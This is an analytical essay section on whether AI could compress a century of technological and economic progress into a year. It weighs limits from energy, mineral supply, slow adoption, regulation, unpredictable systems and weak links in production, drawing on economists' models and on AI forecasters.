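Industry could grow a great deal before it ran out of materials or energy. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that people use only about 0.01% as much energy as reaches Earth in sunlight. Capturing the sunlight on less than 2% of the world's oceans or deserts would supply a hundred times the energy people use now. They also find almost no historical cases of people using up all the available reserves of a valuable mineral. According to Forethought's summary of the interview with Binder, scarcity of raw materials is not a hard barrier.

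These are good arguments about how large the economy could become, but weaker ones about how fast it could get there. A new mine often takes more than ten years to open. AI could speed up the search for ore, the planning and perhaps the permits, but somebody would still have to move the rock and build the refinery.

Energy could also limit the speed of growth. A commenter on *The industrial explosion* objects that a solar-powered factory can't reproduce faster than its panels supply the necessary energy. If a panel takes a year to generate the energy used to make it, and all its output goes into making more panels, the supply of panels doubles in about eight months at best. For a century of growth in a year, a panel would have to generate that energy in about six months, and all its output would still have to go into making panels. An economy could use other sources of energy at first, but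 it would have to build those too.

Very fast growth on Earth would also end soon. If energy use grew along with output, it would match all the sunlight reaching Earth in less than five years at a century of growth per year, or in about three months if output doubled every week. Growth would have to slow well before then, because waste heat would make the planet dangerously hot. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that fusion plants producing half as much power as that sunlight would warm Earth by tens of degrees. Growth could continue in space or come from products that use less energy, but neither would make such fast growth easier to achieve in the first year.

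### Regulation and adoption

An invention has little effect until people use it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the economic effects of AI to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they treat inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, and adopting those products as separate stages, and argue that faster progress in the first does little to speed up the other two.

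Electricity is their main historical example. Nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station, the benefits of electricity were still hard to find in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they redesigned the whole building around the production line and changed how they organised, hired and trained workers.

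Adoption is slower still where mistakes can cause serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool that the health software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One reason was that its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly predicting something the doctor already knew. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because companies could not safely test unreliable cars on public roads on a large scale.

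AI might get round some of these delays. A new company run entirely by AI wouldn't have to retrain anyone or rearrange an old factory, and it could take customers from slower competitors. Amodei suggests that AI could help improve the clinical trial system or create places with less bureaucracy. He also notes that hospitals and patients usually adopt new medicines once regulators have approved them. The Covid vaccines show that governments can act much faster when they think the benefits are large enough.

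But the vaccines were an emergency exception, and regulators could concentrate on a few of them. A century of progress in a year would require similar treatment for thousands of drugs, machines and building methods at once. Societies may also refuse some experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that knowledge about economic policy or new drugs often comes from experiments on people, and they think societies should not let AI developers rapidly expand such experiments.

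Their forecast of decades is less convincing for a world after a takeoff. They consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent, and they deliberately do not try to describe what comes after the advanced AI their essay discusses. Many of their examples are organisations that had to change slowly because people ran them. If AI ran the organisations too, adoption could be much faster. Customers, voters and courts could still slow it down, unless they had also handed over their decisions to AI.

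### Problems that resist prediction

Some problems stay hard however intelligent the researcher is. Amodei gives the example of three bodies in space that pull on one another through gravity. Small errors in measuring their starting positions grow exponentially, so nobody can predict their paths very far ahead. If errors in such a system double every day, measurements a thousand times as precise extend a useful forecast by only ten days.

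AI can often do without exact predictions. An engineer who can't calculate exactly how air will swirl round a wing can still build an aircraft that flies safely in turbulence, and a doctor can give an effective antibiotic without predicting every molecule in the patient's body. This works when people can test a design or control its surroundings. It works less well for a new law or monetary system, because people may respond in unexpected ways and it can't be tested on a separate economy first.

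A lack of data can have the same effect. Amodei doubts that superintelligence would help particle physics much until someone built a larger accelerator, because physicists already have many theories and too little data to choose between them. AI could design the accelerator and help to build it faster, but physicists would still have to wait until it was running.

### Weak links in the economy

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) combines many of these obstacles in one economic model. In the model, production depends on many tasks, and a scarce task, or "weak link", can hold back all the others, as in the Baumol effect that limits AI research.

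They calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some of the economy's tasks while nothing else changed. If those tasks make up a share s of GDP, output multiplies by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

σ again measures how easily one task can replace another, and Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so with that value, unlimited software would raise output by less than 1%. If AI became infinitely good at half of all paid work, which accounts for about a third of GDP, output would rise by a little under a fifth. For output to multiply by 7.2, as it would in a century of 2% annual growth, machines would have to become infinitely productive at tasks that make up about 99% of GDP.

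The result depends heavily on σ. Automating the same third of GDP would raise output by 50% if σ is 0.5, and more than triple it if σ is 0.75. Even the larger increase would be a one-time gain, which the economy might take years to realise.

In Jones and Tonetti's growth model, new ideas improve machines, and machines help produce new ideas. If automation continues as it has across American business since 1950, growth in income per person reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth reaches 9.6% by 2040, and incomes become infinite just before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. As in the earlier models, the infinite result only indicates very fast growth. At 9.6%, the economy makes less than five years of ordinary progress in a year.

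The forecasts are less reliable than these precise figures make them look. Jones and Tonetti label their paper preliminary, and they asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks businesses had automated in each period, an approach they call a "heroic measurement". They also assume that the economy always invests 20% of its output in new capital, though investing much more would make sense if robots were building robots.

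Their fastest case may also be too slow. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than the economists assume, and annual growth to reach at least 30% by 2040. That would be about 13 years of ordinary growth in one year. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces much of the disagreement to weak links, which economists take more seriously than people at AI companies do. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu had already reviewed the arguments for growth about ten times as fast as today's in 2023. They found it plausible if AI could replace most human labour, but thought nobody should be very confident of it.

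In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes once machines can do every essential task, and the industrial explosion also requires machines that can do them all. The two sides disagree about how soon AI and robots will be able to do the last few tasks, such as rewiring an old building or comforting a confused patient at night. If people permanently keep even 5% of tasks, growth in the model eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

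### Mathematics and other work on computers

Mathematics needs almost no physical work. A program can check a formal proof, so when one fails, AI can try again within minutes, without growing cells, building a factory or asking a regulator for permission. AI systems can also work on thousands of problems at once.

People used to be the slowest part of checking proofs. In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After years of work, the referees said they were 99% certain it was right. Hales and a large team then rewrote the proof in a form a computer could check, and finished in 2014. AI that could do this rewriting would remove most of the delay, although people would still have to make sure the computer had checked the theorem they meant.

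Luisa Rodriguez noted, when discussing METR's assessment, that by late 2026 AI had begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. AI has also produced early results in AI research, another field where most work happens on computers. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems have independently found better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety, and that in some situations they predict more accurately which research ideas will work. An automated system also came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference.

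These results show that AI can do original research when it can test its own work, but not how much faster a whole field is moving, since solving one old problem might equal a month of progress or ten years. They also come from the fields where fast progress should be easiest, so they are weak evidence about medicine or manufacturing. Chan and colleagues think AI could become superhuman in mathematics and cybersecurity long before it becomes superhuman in general.

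Fast progress in such fields could make the overall figure misleading. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a century of progress could happen in a decade even if medicine and particle physics stood still, as long as other fields moved fast enough. This is true if progress is averaged across fields. But if mathematics made up a tenth of all progress and everything else kept its old pace, mathematics could raise the average to 100 times the old pace by moving about a thousand times as fast. Most people would not call a year like that a century of technological progress, because their homes, hospitals and trains would have improved only as much as in an ordinary year.

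### Where a century or a decade in a year is conceivable

In the table, something is "conceivable" if no known limit clearly rules it out, even if it is unlikely. This assumes that AI has become far more capable than people.

| Field | A century in one year | A decade in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and theoretical computer science | Conceivable where programs can check the results | Conceivable |
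| Software and research by simulation | Conceivable where tests are quick and reliable | Conceivable |
| Laboratory biology | Not on present methods | Conceivable if most discoveries are independent |
| Medicines that patients actually receive | No | Conceivable only for treatments with large, quick effects |
| Particle physics | No | No, until someone builds much better equipment |
| Industrial output | Not in the first years, and perhaps never | Conceivable once machines can do nearly all the work |
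| Law, education and customs | No | No, as long as people have to agree and learn |

The worry about dependence would still apply if no field, not even mathematics, made a century of progress in a year. If technology advanced at ten times its old pace, a law that took two years to pass would come into force after 20 years' worth of change. Even at twice the old pace, it would come into force after four years' worth. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that at ten times the old pace, only about 200 days would have separated the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb.

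People have leverage while AI systems still need their labour, and slow progress in the physical world could protect them by making that leverage last longer. People may keep it for decades if the number of robots doubles every three years, but they could lose it before most of them notice if the number doubles every few months.

But the same bottlenecks don't slow every danger. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may make the risks arrive sooner, because damage to a single link can harm everything that depends on it. Someone could use an AI system that was superhuman only at writing software to attack the financial system or a virus laboratory. A bank might then have to rely on AI to defend its accounts years before AI had cured many diseases or made the bank's customers much richer.
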